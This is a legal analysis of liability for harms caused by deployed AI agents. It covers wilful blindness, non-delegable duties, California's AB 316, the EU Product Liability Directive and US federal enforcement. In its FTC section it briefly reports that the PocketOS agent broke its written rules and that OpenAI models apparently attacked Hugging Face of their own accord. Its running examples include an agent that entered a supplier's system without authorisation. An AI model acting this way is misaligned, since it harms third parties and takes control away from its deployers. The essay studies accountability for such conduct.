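A deployer might stop reading its agent's logs so that it can honestly say it knew nothing. The US Supreme Court considered a similar tactic in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any US patents but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's, and he failed to find SEB's patent.

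SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing the companies that bought Pentalpha's fryers to infringe SEB's patent by selling them in the United States. The Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, but that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. Wilful blindness requires that the defendant actually believe a fact is very probably true and deliberately act to avoid finding out. The Court rejected the Federal Circuit's looser standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, and said that neither recklessness nor negligence is enough.

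A deployer that never looks at its logs usually meets neither requirement. It may be careless, but it has no particular belief about anyone's patent. Suppose, however, that a patent owner writes to a shop to say that the shop's agent is teaching courier companies to perform every step of a patented method. If the manager thinks this is probably right and switches off the logs so that nobody can check, the shop probably meets both requirements.

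Wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, so it doesn't help prove a claim that doesn't require knowledge. If the shop performs every step through its own agent, it directly infringes regardless of what it knew, although a court can award up to three times the damages for deliberate infringement. In divided infringement, wilful blindness can't replace the direct infringer that inducement requires. If the shop and a courier split the steps and neither is responsible for the other's, no one directly infringes, so the shop hasn't induced infringement even if it deliberately avoided learning about the patent.

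The doctrine comes from criminal law and can also support other claims that require knowledge. It is less certain to help the supplier whose stock system the furniture retailer's agent entered, because the anti-hacking statute requires intentional access. A manager who suspects that an agent is getting into the system but avoids checking does not necessarily intend that access.

### Duties that a business cannot hand over

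A business is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, so it may be tempted to have a contractor run its AI agent. The exception is when the business has a non-delegable duty. It may still hire someone to do the work, but it remains liable if they do it carelessly.

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a car's brakes failed and it hit another vehicle. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes about three months earlier, and the driver had no reason to think the work was faulty. The California Supreme Court held the driver liable for the mechanic's negligence because the duty to keep a car's brakes in working order is non-delegable. The court refused to impose strict liability, so the driver would not have been liable if nobody had been negligent.

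Courts have recognised similar duties for especially dangerous work and for the safety of premises open to the public. The UK Supreme Court added a related category in *Woodland v. Essex County Council* (2013), after a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by a contractor. The court held that a school can owe a non-delegable duty when it takes a child into its care and entrusts part of its own educational role to someone else.

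By that reasoning, a care home that hires a company to manage residents' medication with an AI agent could remain responsible for the company's mistakes, because the residents depend on the home and have no say in how it organises the work. A shop whose contractor uses an agent to compare prices or collect debts has no such relationship with the people affected. A retailer that lets an agent control the lifts in its building is in a position more like the care home's, at least if a customer gets hurt.

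The injured person must show that the duty is non-delegable, and US courts do not assume this. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court declined to read such a duty into the federal statute against housing discrimination, because nothing in the statute or its history supported one. The injured person must also prove that someone performed the duty carelessly. If the contractor chose and supervised its agent well and the agent still ordered the wrong medicine, the care home can argue that nobody was careless. A court could reject that argument by treating the agent's conduct as the contractor's and comparing it with what a competent pharmacist would have done.

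### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 added this rule as Civil Code section 1714.46, effective January 2026 (quoted from Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

Under the section, defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The shop whose agent called a customer a thief can't argue that the agent, rather than the shop, decided to send the email. But it can argue that the customer lost her job for some other reason, or that the shop's tests gave it no reason to expect such an email. It can also blame the developer for a faulty update.

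The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports that the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The analysis reports no known case of a defendant using the autonomy defence successfully. It cites Air Canada as a defendant that tried, by describing its chatbot as a separate legal entity.

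Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's statement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The section removes a defence but creates no liability, so the customer must still prove every element of her claim. If both the shop and the developer took reasonable care, she may have nobody to sue successfully. The bill therefore doesn't ensure that some legal entity will answer if AI violates the law, although Krell said in the Senate analysis that it does.

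The barred argument is also hard to separate from the permitted ones. The same log could support both the barred claim that the agent acted on its own and the permitted claim that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The ban probably matters most when a defendant argues that the agent's decision was a superseding cause, an intervening event so independent that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Even then, the defendant will point out that the section still allows evidence about causation.

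The ban is unlikely to affect patent claims. The section refers to an "action" without naming particular kinds, but federal law determines what counts as patent infringement and which defences are available, and a state cannot change either. The ban would also be of little use to a patent owner, because direct infringement requires no fault, and a deployer that denies performing a step is disputing something the patent owner must prove, not raising a defence. If the same lawsuit includes a claim under California law, such as one for stealing trade secrets, the ban could apply to that claim.

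### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets some victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

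Liability falls mainly on manufacturers, including component makers such as the developer of a model inside another company's agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service can count as its manufacturer.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

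- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The directive gives no claim to a business that loses its database, or to a person who loses only money or reputation, for example because an agent signs them up for an expensive sponsorship or calls them a thief.

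A shop that only uses another company's agent is not the agent's manufacturer, so an injured customer can't bring a claim against the shop under the directive, however little the shop supervised the agent. The shop loses this protection if it builds an agent for its own use or markets one under its own name. Giving a product ordinary instructions within its intended purpose is unlikely to be a substantial modification. Retraining a customer-service model to recommend medicines might be one, because it creates a danger that the original developer may not have planned for.

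National rules on fault still apply to deployers. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and must rely on existing national rules, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. National laws can also differ on the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer that proves scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer might invoke it for behaviour that no known test would have revealed. Finland and Luxembourg excluded this defence under the previous directive, and the new one allows countries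 to restrict it under certain conditions.

### Federal enforcement in the United States

US federal officials have so far relied mainly on existing law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would "resist this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he was chairman. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences. He also said that when companies had announced that agents broke loose, audit trails showed the agents following instructions.

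His view of attribution is essentially the tool rule. His account of the facts is less convincing, because the PocketOS agent broke its written rules and, as far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's models chose to attack Hugging Face themselves. A person holding a hammer chooses what to hit, so comparing an agent to a hammer is little help in deciding whether a deployer was at fault for a target it never chose.

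Brinsa points out that these remarks are not law and that Ferguson has taken a narrower view of when suppliers are responsible. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing software could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that a company selling a product with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer plans to use it illegally. With Ferguson as chairman, the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025. In April 2026, he told a Senate committee that the FTC should not become a "general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). By October the agency had nevertheless subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

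The FTC enforces a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so it could act against a company that gave an agent access to customers' accounts without adequate limits. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) predicts that companies will need logs showing who authorised each task and what permissions the agent had. Consumers can't sue under the statute themselves, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC has often been unable to recover money for them.

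President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 requires the attorney general to prioritise criminal enforcement against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order specifically mentions using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose. It creates no new offence and gives victims no right to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that this instruction, unlike several others in the order, has no deadline.

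The order names statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, all of which require a guilty state of mind. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that this requirement leaves hacking laws poorly equipped to deal with AI agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports. Prosecutors have an obvious case against a deployer that sends an agent to break into a competitor's network. They have no obvious case against the furniture retailer that typed "cut late deliveries" and never checked on its agent, unless they can prove that someone there intended the agent to enter the supplier's system.
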